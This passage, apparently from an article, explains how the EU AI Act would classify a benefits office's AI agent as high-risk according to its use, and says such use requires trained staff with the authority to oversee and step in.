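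But for people who apply for benefits, the most important change is that nobody reads their files any more. Only the EU Act clearly imposes new duties because of what the office did, and those duties depend on what the AI is used for, not on how autonomous it is. Letting the agent book staff train tickets unattended would not count as high-risk. The January service could have been high-risk from the start if it had recommended which claims to reject, even with an official making every decision.

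Once the use is high-risk, the Act requires people to be able to oversee the agent effectively while it is in use. The office would therefore have to give somebody the training and authority to step in, but the company could keep selling the same model.
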